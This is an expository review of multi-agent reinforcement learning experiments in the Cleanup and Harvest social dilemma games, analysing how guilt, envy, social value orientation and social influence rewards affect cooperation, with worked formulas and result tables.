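Selfish agents did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had guilt, two of them consistently removed large amounts of waste and the collective return rose sharply. The group did not rely on fines, but those two agents did most of the cleaning.

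In Harvest, a single envious agent fined the agents that overharvested, and the whole group then harvested more sustainably. Ten fines in an episode cancel out the reward from 510 apples, so Hughes and colleagues plotted the number of apples eaten separately from the collective return. They describe this form of cooperation as grossly inefficient and compare it to laboratory experiments in which people also give up a lot to punish each other.

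Later work that uses these results for comparison reports that the inequity-averse groups earned a collective return of about 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The selfish agents that Wang and colleagues trained, with a different algorithm, settled at 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. That Harvest score is what they would earn by picking apples as fast as they could. The inequity-averse groups' return in Cleanup is only 55 per agent, whereas human players in Hughes and colleagues (2025) ate 372 apples each when everyone cooperated. The versions of the game differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that guilt made the agents only partly cooperative.

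The two penalties needed different numbers of inequity-averse agents because guilt changes the behaviour only of agents that have it, whereas fines make defecting less rewarding for any agent that might be fined, including those with no social reward. With guilt alone, a selfish agent can keep eating while the others clean.

### Delaying the penalties

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by delaying the penalties. They delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, where they measured collective return, and the envy penalty in Harvest, where they measured apples eaten. The delayed penalties no longer helped in either game.

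Incentives alone cannot easily explain this. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a 20-step delay lowers the present value of a penalty by only 18%, so an agent that already understood the game would hardly change its behaviour. A learner, however, has to work out which action caused the penalty. If an agent eats in the orchard and then walks to the river, a late guilt penalty can arrive while it is cleaning, and it may learn to avoid cleaning. An envious agent that fines someone gets no relief until the delay has passed, so it may never discover that fining helps.

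The experiment is good evidence that the penalties work by making something easier to learn, but weaker evidence that they act as an early warning of long-term damage, because agents would struggle to learn from a badly timed penalty whatever it was for. A more direct test would deliver the penalties on time and vary how long the damage takes to appear, for instance by changing how quickly the apples regrow. If the early-warning account is right, inequity aversion should help most when the damage takes longest to appear.

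### Clear feedback in Cleanup, noisy feedback in Harvest

The delay experiment does not explain why guilt suits Cleanup and envy suits Harvest. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt gives agents clear feedback in Cleanup and noisy feedback in Harvest. In Cleanup, they argue, a guilty agent quickly learns by trial and error that cleaning the river is the fastest way to reduce its guilt, because the new apples let the others catch up. In Harvest, how far ahead an agent is depends on which apples happen to be nearby, which constantly changes, so guilt is a poor indicator of whether the agent has been harvesting sustainably.

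Envy, by contrast, helps more in Harvest than in Cleanup. In Harvest, agents can fine another agent when and where it overharvests. In Cleanup, a fine can discourage free-riding without encouraging cleaning, since a free rider can also avoid fines by running away or staying idle.

An agent can reduce its guilt more easily by not eating, a possibility that is missing from the argument about guilt. Once the agent leaves the orchard, its record shrinks by 2.5% per step (at a smoothing factor of 0.975). Cleaning narrows the gap further only after new apples grow and another agent eats them. Until then, guilt falls at the same rate whether the agent cleans or stands still.

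Later experiments suggest that agents do find this easier way. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up a strong penalty for being ahead, calculated from the others' true rewards, the agents stopped eating. Groups with this reward harvested nothing in any of the runs used for tuning, and the search for good settings ended with a weak penalty. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the smoothed record covers only the past. An agent that has just cleaned therefore seems far behind one that has just eaten, even when apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

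Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller retest in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* and found more sharing but no more cleaning. They trained pairs of agents, some selfish and some with both guilt and envy. In their harder version of Cleanup, the cleaning beam failed half the time.

| Result for each pair | Selfish | Guilt and envy |
|---|---|---|
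| Cleanup: points per step | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Cleanup: equality | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Cleanup: cleaning actions per step | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Harvest: points per step | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Harvest: equality | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Inequity aversion made earnings in Cleanup much more equal but barely changed the amount of cleaning. Wei and colleagues attribute the greater equality mainly to free riders leaving some apples for their partners. This fits poorly with the idea that cleaning is the obvious way to relieve guilt. However, two agents face a much weaker dilemma than five. In all ten selfish pairs, one agent cleaned anyway, presumably because it could eat enough of the resulting apples to make cleaning worthwhile. Guilt may help more in larger groups, where a selfish agent has less reason to clean.

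The Harvest results suggest a simpler reason for guilt's weak effect there, which is that the signal was missing rather than noisy. The selfish pairs stripped the orchard and still ended up almost perfectly equal. If every agent overharvests at the same pace, none is ahead, so the formula produces no guilt however badly the orchard is doing. In Cleanup, the selfish pairs split into a cleaner and an eater, leaving a large gap between them that can produce guilt.

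Agents can earn equal rewards over a whole episode and still have temporary gaps during it, and these gaps may be larger among five agents spread over a map than between two. The gaps would also affect an envious agent far more than a guilty one, because the best weight on envy was a hundred times the best weight on guilt. A small lead that causes almost no guilt can therefore still provoke a fine.

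### Which behaviour agents learn first

Hughes and colleagues also connect the contrast to whether agents first learn to cooperate or to defect. Their argument starts from a large group, in which one player's choice has almost no effect on what the others earn. Suppose cooperators earn c = 1 and defectors earn d = 3, and let p be the share of the other players who cooperate. A defector is 2 points ahead of every cooperator and level with every other defector, so with guilt its payoff is

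d − βp(d − c).

A cooperator never earns more than anyone else, so guilt doesn't change its payoff of 1. The table shows the effect of giving guilt or envy a weight of 2.

| Share of others who cooperate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector with guilt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cooperator with guilt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector with envy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperator with envy | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

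With guilt, cooperating pays better than defecting once more than half of the others cooperate. For any other weight, cooperating pays once p is greater than 1/β, so a β of 4 needs only a quarter of the group and a β of 1 or less is never enough. The payoffs c and d cancel out, which means that the size of the temptation makes no difference. (The paper's appendix, where this argument appears, swaps the symbols and uses α for guilt and β for envy.)

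This requirement is stricter than in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a β above 0.4 was enough to remove greed. In that game, defecting against a cooperator raised the defector's points and lowered the cooperator's, and both changes widened the gap and added to the defector's guilt. In the large group, only the defector's gain widens the gap.

Guilt can therefore keep a group cooperating, but it cannot get a group of defectors to start. In Cleanup, no apples grow until somebody cleans, so agents have nothing to free-ride on until at least one has learned to clean. In Harvest, agents are rewarded for eating from the first step, and they can learn to eat quickly long before they learn restraint. By then, there are few cooperators left for a defector to feel guilty about.

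An envious cooperator suffers most when nearly everyone else defects. It would then do better to defect too, as in the two-player payoff tables, unless it has a fining beam it can use to reduce the defectors' earnings. On this view, envy helps in Harvest because it gives agents the strongest reason to fine others when defection is already widespread.

The observed groups in Cleanup do not fit the arithmetic very well. Two of the five guilty agents did most of the cleaning, so for each cleaner, only one of the four others cooperated. At 25% cooperation and a weight of 2, a defector gets 2 points and a cooperator gets 1, so both cleaners should quit. The fixed payoffs leave out that in the actual game, a cleaner that quits also reduces the growth of apples for everyone, including itself. This may be why the last few cleaners keep cleaning. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues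 made a similar complaint, questioning why payoffs should change linearly with the number of cooperators. They do not in the version of Clean Up by Guo and colleagues, where apples start growing only when at least three agents clean.

Agents in Harvest also don't learn in the simple order the argument requires. Untrained agents leave plenty of apples by accident because they are bad at picking them. Wei and colleagues found that the collective return of their selfish pairs climbed steeply to a peak, then fell to a much lower level. By then the pairs were emptying the orchard before the episode ended. These pairs had high and fairly sustainable returns before they learned to overharvest. If guilt keeps cooperating groups together, it should be able to keep pairs at such returns, but the pairs with guilt and envy also fell from their peak.

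Hughes and colleagues use this kind of accidental cooperation to explain why fines work. An agent that is just starting to explore defection does it clumsily and gains little, so a fine can easily outweigh the gain and deter the agent before it becomes skilled. That is plausible, and it explains how one envious agent could be enough. But it means that agents in Harvest start out cooperating in effect, so guilt should be able to work too. Hughes and colleagues still need to explain why accidental restraint is enough for fines to work but not for guilt. The lack of inequality in Harvest could be the reason, because agents that all gradually speed up together never have cause for guilt.

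### Whether a guilt weight of 0.05 is strong enough

The large-group argument works only if the guilt weight is above 1, but the best weight in the experiments was 0.05. Economists normally keep the weight below 1, as Hashidate does in defining inequity aversion, because a player with a higher weight who is ahead would prefer to lose points even if nobody else gained.

Smoothing can close the gap between the two numbers. An apple stays in an agent's record after the step on which the agent eats it, and the agent pays the guilt penalty again at every later step on whatever remains. If the agent stays ahead of all the others, one apple costs it a total of

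β × (1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = β / (1 − γλ).

The calculation below follows directly from the 2018 paper's formulas, though it does not appear in the paper. It gives the total weight when β = 0.05 and the share of cooperators that would then make cooperation worthwhile.

| Smoothing factor γλ | Multiplier 1/(1 − γλ) | Total guilt weight | Cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.5 | No share is enough |
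| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | No share is enough |
| 0.975 | 40 | 2 | More than 50% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | More than 20% |

A β of 0.05 is therefore strong enough only if the smoothing factor is above 0.95. Wang and colleagues used 0.975, which gives a total weight of 2, the same as in the worked example. Discounting reduces this weight because later parts of the penalty count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99, the total weight drops to about 1.4, and the share of cooperators needed rises from 50% to about 70%. All of these weights are upper limits, since the penalty stops when the others catch up or the episode ends.

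Reusing the 2018 weights with a different smoothing factor in effect tests a different preference. Lowering the factor from 0.975 to 0.95 halves the total weight and, by this calculation, removes the incentive to cooperate.

The calculation also helps explain why strong guilt stopped Mohamed and colleagues' agents from eating. At a total weight of 2, an agent that is ahead of everybody gains 1 point from an apple and loses up to 2 in guilt. Each extra apple becomes a net loss at exactly the weight where guilt makes cooperation worthwhile in the large-group argument. The formula rewards an agent for cleaning, but also for leaving the apple alone. The game's own reward favours cleaning, because a cleaner can come back and eat some of the apples that grow. The range of useful weights may therefore be narrow, since agents still gain by free-riding if β is too low and give up eating before they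 learn to clean if it is too high.

### Who gets fined

The explanation for Harvest assumes that the agents fined are the ones that damage the orchard. But the envy penalty depends only on which agents have recently earned more. An agent that picks carefully from a dense region can be well ahead of the others, while one that eats the last apple in a poor patch may be behind them and provoke no envy.

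Hughes and colleagues ran three small two-player games that show how far envy is from a judgement about behaviour. Each player had its own room, and one of them could press a button:

| Game | Starting position | What the button does | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take apples | The other player has twice as many apples | Removes the other player's uneaten apples | Agents with envy |
| Give apples | The player has twice as many apples as the other | Adds apples to the other room at no cost | Agents with guilt |
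| Dictate apples | The player has all the apples | Sends its uneaten apples to the other room | Agents with guilt |

Hughes and colleagues designed the games to resemble experiments in which people divide money with a stranger, and most people in those experiments give some away. Selfish agents had no reason to press the button, and they learned not to. The results confirm that the penalties produce recognisable guilt and envy. In Take apples, though, the envious agent destroyed the richer player's apples without gaining any itself, even though that player had done nothing wrong and had only started with more.

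At the weights used in the 2018 study, an agent that fires the fining beam gives up far less reward than it can save. In the earlier example, the agent with a record of 6 loses 5 points per step because one other agent has a record of 10. Firing a fine takes 1 point from the envious agent and lowers the leader's record from 10 to −40. If both then keep eating at the same pace and the smoothing factor is 0.975, the leader needs about 100 steps to get back above 6, so the envious agent avoids losing up to 500 points. Firing would be worthwhile even over a much smaller lead, which would explain why the groups in Harvest lost so much to fines. These losses can even exceed the value of the harvest. In a retest by Mohamed and colleagues with seven agents that had both penalties, the average collective return in Commons Harvest was −1,935.

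An agent that keeps getting fined for being ahead can learn to stay level with the envious agent or out of its range without learning to spare the last apples in a patch. In that case, the group will harvest sustainably only if the envious agent eats slowly, perhaps because it spends time chasing and fining others. Collective return, apples eaten and sustainability cannot distinguish this slow eating from the effect of fines aimed at overharvesting. A record of what each agent had eaten just before it was fined would distinguish them, and a run of Harvest without the fining beam would show how much of the benefit depends on fines.

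The layout of the map may be another reason why envy fails in Cleanup. An envious agent in Harvest often has a target nearby, but a cleaner in Cleanup has to leave the river to fine the free riders in the orchard. Wang and colleagues found far less fining in Cleanup than in Harvest, although their agents had other social rewards. Guilt and envy also give agents no reason to start cleaning at the beginning of the game, because no agent can get ahead until somebody cleans.

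A reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues objected that the results came from selected games in selected settings. The comparison includes only one public goods game, where agents must provide something, and one commons game, where they must refrain from taking something. The two games also differ in whether agents can earn anything at the start, whether cooperators and defectors meet, and how unequal selfish agents become. Any of these other differences could produce the same pattern of results.

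Another reviewer noted that guilty agents are easy to exploit and asked what each type of agent earns in a mixed group. Those earnings affect whether such preferences could spread among agents that compete for points. A lone envious agent in Harvest loses 1 point for every fine it imposes and spends time policing that it could have spent eating, while all five agents benefit from the apples it saves. Policing is therefore itself a public good in terms of extrinsic reward, and selfish agents would do better to leave it to someone else.

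## Social value orientation in Harvest and Cleanup

Guilt and envy depend on how many points separate two agents. McKee and colleagues tried a social reward based on proportions, which gives each agent a target for how much the others should earn relative to itself. They took the idea from social psychology, where a person's social value orientation (SVO) is the weight they put on other people's outcomes compared with their own.

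*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a widely used test of SVO in which people divide money between themselves and someone else six times. In one item, a person keeps between 50 and 100 out of 150, and the other person gets the rest. The average amounts give an angle, which is near 0° for people who consider only their own payoff and near 45° for people who value both payoffs equally. When Murphy and colleagues gave students this test and two older ones, about 59% of the results were prosocial and 35% individualistic. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.30 between people's SVO and how much they cooperated.

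### The reward angle

McKee and colleagues turned the idea into a reward in two steps. They first define an agent's reward angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the other agents / own reward)

The agent then learns from its extrinsic reward r minus a penalty for being away from its target angle:

U = r − w × |θ_target − θ|

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. An agent that earns as much as the others on average has an angle of 45°. The angle rises towards 90° as the others pull ahead and falls towards 0° as the agent pulls ahead of them. As in the work on inequity aversion, the comparison uses smoothed records of recent rewards. The target angles ranged from 0° (individualistic) through 45° (prosocial) to 90° (altruistic).

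The table works out the angle for some situations in a group of five.

| Situation | Agent's angle | Distance from a 45° target | Distance from a 75° target | Distance from a 90° target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five overharvest and earn 20 each | 45° | 0° | 30° | 45° |
| All five hold back and earn 50 each | 45° | 0° | 30° | 45° |
| A cleaner earns nothing while others eat | 90° | 45° | 15° | 0° |
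| Three agents eat equally while two clean: one of the eaters | 27° | 18° | 48° | 63° |
| Only one agent eats: the eater | 0° | 45° | 75° | 90° |

Every agent earns two and a half times as much when all hold back as when all overharvest, but the reward angle is 45° in both cases. The angle depends only on the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' average, so multiplying everyone's reward by the same number doesn't change it.

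A 45° target therefore differs from what many people would call "prosocial". Murphy and colleagues separate two motives that older tests had mixed up. Some people want to maximize the total, and others want equal shares. On a chart of possible divisions, the 45° line marks the equal ones, whether the amounts are large or small, so an agent with a 45° target wants equality. Its social reward resembles guilt and envy, with the gap measured as an angle.

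Later papers kept the name but changed the formula. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) adds the agent's own reward times cos θ to the others' average reward times sin θ, without smoothing. Mohamed and colleagues use a similar blend. In the example above, the blend gives a 45° agent about 71 points when everyone holds back and 28 when everyone overharvests, while the social term in the 2020 formula is zero in both cases. Results for "SVO agents" in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

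A 0° target also differs slightly from plain selfishness, because the formula reduces a 0° agent's reward whenever the others earn anything, while a selfish agent's reward doesn't depend on what they earn. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, since the 0° populations learned much like selfish agents in earlier studies. The 0° populations fined each other heavily at first, soon stopped, and never learned to cooperate.

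### A gradual rise in one game and a jump in the other

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five of them at random for each episode, so agents had to play with changing partners. They first set the weights, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, by testing populations made up entirely of altruists. They then trained two kinds of population in each game:

- 12 uniform populations, four with every target at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°
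- 80 mixed populations, with targets drawn from a bell curve. The mean was 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°, and the standard deviation ranged from 5.6° to 11.3°.

The returns below are averages over populations at the end of training, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Targets | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (102) | 0.90 | −10 (12) | 0.16 |
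| All 45° | 666 (52) | 0.97 | 1 (2) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 (248) | 0.29 | 564 (235) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 (575) | 0.90 | 0 (6) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 (107) | 0.94 | 2 (2) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (236) | 0.95 | 6 (7) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (122) | 0.91 | 319 (335) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (233) | 0.76 | 1,939 (561) | 0.87 |

These totals appear to cover all 30 agents, because they would not otherwise fit the median returns that McKee and colleagues report. If so, a total of 588 is about 20 points per agent, and 1,939 is about 65. The equality scores for Cleanup mean little in the rows where agents earned almost nothing.

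In HarvestPatch, the return of the mixed populations rises with each increase in the mean angle, though the gains below 60° are small compared with the spread between populations. In Cleanup, the return doesn't rise up to a mean angle of 45°. At 60°, the standard deviation of the return is larger than its mean, which suggests that some populations learned to keep the river clean and others failed completely. At 75°, the return is six times as high as at 60°.

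### Why a 45° target does so little

The formula itself can account for much of this contrast, although McKee and colleagues did not test the explanation that follows.

In HarvestPatch, the 0° populations overharvested and still had an equality of 0.90. Their agents were already close to 45°, so selfish agents roughly meet a 45° target anyway. The penalty also doesn't grow when the orchard dies, because once everybody stops earning, all the smoothed rewards shrink at the same rate and their ratio stays the same. Five agents with a 45° target that strip the orchard at the same pace therefore stay at exactly 45° and receive no penalty.

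An agent with a target above 45° has an incentive to earn less than the others. The simplest way to do that in HarvestPatch is to eat less, which also helps preserve the orchard. Because each patch survives or dies separately, more restraint can save more patches, which is consistent with a gradual rise in return.

Eating fewer apples doesn't clean the river in Cleanup, so some agents have to clean it. A cleaner that earns nothing while others eat has an angle of 90°, which is as far from a 45° target as if it had taken all the apples itself. The eaters in the same group, at 27°, are much closer to 45°. A 45° target therefore discourages the cleaning on which everybody's apples depend, and a larger w would discourage it more. An agent with a 90° target incurs no penalty while it cleans. Guo and colleagues later tested the formula again and found a similar jump in returns above 45° in Cleanup,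 though returns also jumped in their version of Harvest.

A 45° agent could still benefit from cleaning if it returned to the orchard soon enough to catch up with the others' apple count. But it would have to learn the whole sequence of cleaning and then returning, and the penalty starts as soon as the others eat the first new apples.

### The angle before anyone has earned anything

Cleanup usually starts with no apples, so at first every agent's record is zero. The angle is then the arctangent of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. McKee and colleagues give no rule for this case, and the choice of rule affects whether any agent has a reason to start cleaning.

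Standard software functions that take the two numbers separately return an angle of 0° when both are zero, and adding a tiny constant to the denominator gives the same result. If an agent then cleans and the others eat all the new apples, its angle goes from 0° to 90°.

| Target | Distance from target before cleaning | Distance after cleaning | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 15° | 75° | Much larger |
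| 30° | 30° | 60° | Larger |
| 45° | 45° | 45° | None |
| 60° | 60° | 30° | Smaller |
| 75° | 75° | 15° | Much smaller |
| 90° | 90° | 0° | Gone |

Under this rule, an agent has a social reason to start cleaning only if its target is above 45°, which is where the returns in Cleanup begin to rise. If the program instead treated a group with no earnings as equal, at 45°, the threshold would be 67.5°. Agents with a 60° target would then have a reason not to clean, and the success of some populations with a mean of 60° would have to come from their more altruistic members or from chance. Either rule gives a jump somewhere in the upper half of the range. If the program dropped the penalty until somebody earned a point, no target would give an agent a reason to start cleaning, and the results of 75° populations would be hard to explain.

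Guilt, by contrast, never gives an agent a reason to start cleaning. An altruistic agent may have a reason, because it wants the others to have more than it does, and they have nothing when the orchard is barren. This problem hardly arises in HarvestPatch, where agents can eat apples from the first step.

### Workers and receivers

The uniform populations of altruists had high returns, but their equality scores were only 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup. If a fraction of a population shares all the reward equally and the rest get nothing, the equality score equals that fraction. In a population of 30, a score of 0.29 would result if about nine agents split all the reward equally, and 0.41 if about twelve did.

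McKee and colleagues describe agents splitting into two roles. Most worked for the group and got their reward from the social term, while a minority specialised in eating, against their own preference. The agents kept to these roles regardless of who else was in their group.

A group made up entirely of altruists cannot satisfy all its members. An agent with an angle above 45° earns less than the average of the others, which cannot be true of every agent at once, so at least one must end up at 45° or below. McKee and colleagues compare the split with an observation by the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut (1978) about two-person games. In some of these games, if one player acts out of concern for the other, the second player does better by following its own payoffs than by showing the same concern.

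The formula also suggests why the split should be so lopsided and so stable. Take an altruist in HarvestPatch whose partners each eat one apple every 20 steps, and assume angles in radians and a smoothing factor of 0.975, the value Wang and colleagues used. One more apple is worth 1 point to the agent. The penalty it adds, summed over the following steps, depends on what the agent has been doing:

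| The agent's recent eating | Extra penalty from one more apple |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 3.9 points |
| As much as the others | About 1.8 points |
| Five times as much as the others | About 0.15 points |

An agent that has eaten little does better to eat nothing, while one that is already far ahead does better to keep eating. Small differences early in training can therefore grow into fixed roles. In the extreme case, where only one agent eats, its angle is 0° however much it eats. It therefore receives the full penalty regardless, and eating more apples still adds to its reward.

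The penalty is also large compared with the game's own reward, so it is not surprising that most of the altruists in HarvestPatch stopped eating. An altruist at 45° loses about 0.16 points per step, or 157 per episode, while the altruists ate only about 52 apples each on average.

If nine of the 30 agents do the eating, a random group of five usually has one or two harvesters, and about one group in seven has none. Having fewer harvesters makes the dilemma easier, as in the runs that Jaques and colleagues discarded. The altruists may have reached their record return of 1,553 in HarvestPatch largely because fewer of them harvested, so those who did had less need to hold back.

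In Cleanup, agents have to clean the river as well as leave apples for others, and the altruists did much worse there than the mixed populations with a mean of 75°. One likely reason is that an idle altruist has the same 90° angle as one that cleans, provided the others are eating something. Once a few apples are growing, further cleaning doesn't increase its social reward. A 75° agent is on target when the others earn 3.7 times as much as it does. It can eat more without moving away from its target only if the others eat more too, which gives it a reason to keep the river clean. A prosocial reward that added the others' points to the agent's own would give it a reason to keep cleaning at any positive weight on their points, because the reward keeps growing with their earnings.

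### What the typical agent earned

A few agents with high returns can raise the total on their own, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which is the return of the middle agent when the population is ranked by return.

| Median return | Uniform populations | Mixed populations |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 15.8 | 27.8 |
| Cleanup | 4.2 | 14.4 |

Both differences were statistically significant. The typical agent did better in the mixed populations, but it is less clear that the mixture was responsible, because the comparison pools all targets and the mixed and uniform populations had different sets of targets. Two-thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0° or 45°, which fail in Cleanup at any degree of mixing. In HarvestPatch, the uniform average also includes the altruists, whose median must have been very low. If the 0° and 45° populations had medians close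 to their means of 20 and 22, the altruists' median was only about 6, although their mean was 52.

Only the 45° target has both uniform and mixed populations. Mixing raised the total there only slightly, from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the mean target was high. McKee and colleagues found no such effect in Cleanup.

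To study behaviour, they then chose one successful population for each game and recorded 100 episodes. Both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch, but the effect was modest. A target 10° higher raised an agent's score by about 0.065 on a scale where 1 means the agent never ate a last apple. Agents with higher targets also kept farther away from other agents, so fewer of them harvested the same patch.

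In Cleanup, a 10° higher target was associated with about 17 more units of waste removed per episode. The more altruistic agents also left for the river earlier, while apples were still in view, and this held after McKee and colleagues controlled for how often each agent went. Leaving early matters because a group that waits until the orchard is empty may have to clean for a while before it can eat again.

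### Unequal roles without unequal earnings

In Cleanup, agents in the same population did different amounts of the cleaning. But the populations with a mean of 75° had an equality of 0.87, the highest in that game. Some agents must be in the river while others are in the orchard, and their total rewards can still be similar if the cleaners return to the orchard to eat or if different agents clean in different groups. The groups change every episode, so an agent with a target of 75° might be the most altruistic member of one group and the least altruistic of the next.

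A 45° target penalizes temporary inequality even when rewards even out later, because the penalty applies to the gap at each moment and not to the total at the end. Smoothing rewards over time helps only with short cleaning trips. The records fade quickly, so an agent that cleans for a long time is still penalized for inequality, even if it makes up the difference later.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, see division of labour as the key to Cleanup. They point to earlier two-agent runs in which the successful pair had one agent picking apples and the other staying by the river, while a failed pair competed for apples. In their method, agents learn what share of their reward to give to each of the others, so an agent that picks apples can give part of its reward to one that cleans the river. Each agent's policy also depends on its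 pattern of sharing, which helps the agents settle into separate roles. With sharing, a cleaner no longer has to accept earning less or find its own way back to the apples, as it does in the SVO experiments.

Different targets could help a group choose who cleans, since the agent with the highest target has the most to gain from going first. The results of McKee and colleagues fit that idea, but they don't separate the effect of having different targets from the effect of the target itself, because the researchers didn't train a uniform population at 75°. If 30 agents that all had that target also reached about 1,900 points in Cleanup, the success of the mixed populations would come mainly from agents wanting others to have more while still wanting some apples, rather than from diversity.

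## Social influence in Harvest and Cleanup

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both require each agent to know the others' rewards. Jaques and colleagues wanted a social reward that works without this knowledge, so they gave each agent a bonus for actions that change what another agent is likely to do.

### How the influence reward works

Take two agents, K and J. The bonus for K compares two sets of probabilities. One describes what J will do given the action K has just taken. The other is J's average behaviour across all the actions K could have taken instead, weighted by how likely each was. The more the two sets differ, the larger the bonus:

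c = Σⱼ D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)]

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the agents' actions, sⱼ is J's situation, and the sum runs over every agent that K can influence. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. K then learns from αe + βc, where e is the game's own reward. (In this formula α and β are only the weights on points and influence, not envy and guilt.)

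Suppose K can walk or stand still, while J can go to the orchard or keep cleaning. J goes to the orchard 90% of the time if K walks and 10% of the time if K stands still. Judging from J's situation, K walks a quarter of the time, so on average J goes to the orchard 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the time. The bonuses are:

- for walking, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79
- for standing still, 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.12

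Walking earns more because it moves J further from its usual behaviour. K's average bonus is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.12, or about 0.29. This average equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much K's action reveals about J's. Jaques and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general. They reward K for each action separately so that K can more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

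The bonus also depends on how often K does each thing:

| How often K walks | Bonus for walking | Bonus for standing still | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

If K always walks, J's response to walking is the same as J's average behaviour, so K earns no influence reward. An agent earns this reward only by varying its actions in a way that others respond to, so one that never stops cleaning earns none, however many apples its cleaning provides.

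The formula doesn't include anyone's welfare. If J were running away from K's fining beam instead of going to the orchard, the same probabilities would give K the same bonus. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) also notes that the reward ignores whether influence benefits either agent. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) likewise lists social influence separately from methods in which agents give weight to each other's rewards.

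Any gain in cooperation therefore has to come indirectly. Jaques and colleagues expected the bonus to make agents coordinate and to make learning less noisy. The more agents there are, the more an agent's learning signal fluctuates for reasons it cannot account for. Some of that noise disappears if the agents' actions depend on each other in ways they can observe.

### Three versions of the reward

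Jaques and colleagues tested three versions, which differ in who can influence whom and in what the calculation requires.

| Version | Who can earn the bonus | What the calculation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | One to four agents, for influencing the rest | Access to the other agents' networks |
| Messages | Every agent, for influencing any other | Access to the other agents' networks, and a channel for messages |
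| Learned model | Every agent, for influencing those it can see | Only a view of what others do |

In the basic version, influencers act first at each step, and the other agents see those actions before choosing their own. Influencers cannot influence each other, because each would have to act before the other.

In the second version, each agent sends a symbol at every step, which all the others receive at the next step. The influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses symbols. The part that moves the agent learns from the game's points alone, so agents have no incentive to respond to a symbol unless doing so earns them more points. Jaques and colleagues argue that this prevents harmful influence, since agents can ignore useless or misleading messages.

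The third version lets agents train independently. Each agent has an extra network that learns to predict the others' next actions from what the agent sees. The agent uses this network to estimate how the others would have acted if it had done something else. Predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight, so an agent earns the bonus only for influencing agents it can see.

### Scores in the two games

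All groups had five agents and learned with A3C, the algorithm used in the 2018 inequity-aversion study. The scores for inequity aversion come from that study, and the others come from new runs. The table also shows each score as a multiple of the selfish baseline.

| Final collective reward | Cleanup | Multiple | Harvest | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish baseline | 89 | 1 | 485 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 3.1 | 750 | 1.5 |
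| Influence, basic | 190 | 2.1 | 1,073 | 2.2 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 1.9 | 951 | 2.0 |
| Influence, learned model | 392 | 4.4 | 588 | 1.2 |

Every influence version beat the selfish baseline in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The learned model had the highest score in Cleanup and the lowest of the three influence versions in Harvest.

This reversal comes only from the version with the learned model. With it, agents earned more than four times the baseline in Cleanup but only a fifth more than the baseline in Harvest. In the basic and message versions, agents earned roughly twice the baseline in both games.

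Jaques and colleagues also trained agents with a prosocial reward. An η of 0.85 worked best in both games and raised collective reward, but the agents' earnings were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, no prosocial group earned more than 20 points in total with all five agents earning above zero.

### Signalling by moving

Jaques and colleagues examined recordings of high-scoring groups to find out how influence helped. In one Cleanup group, only one of the five agents had the influence reward. The other four wandered around while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only when going after an apple.

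The influencer's movements therefore showed the other agents whether there were any apples. In one recorded moment, the influencer walked towards an apple that a second agent could not see, and the second agent became more likely to head that way. In another, an agent cleaning the river was too far from the orchard to see whether any apples had grown. The influencer could see the whole orchard and did not walk towards it, which indicated that there were no apples yet.

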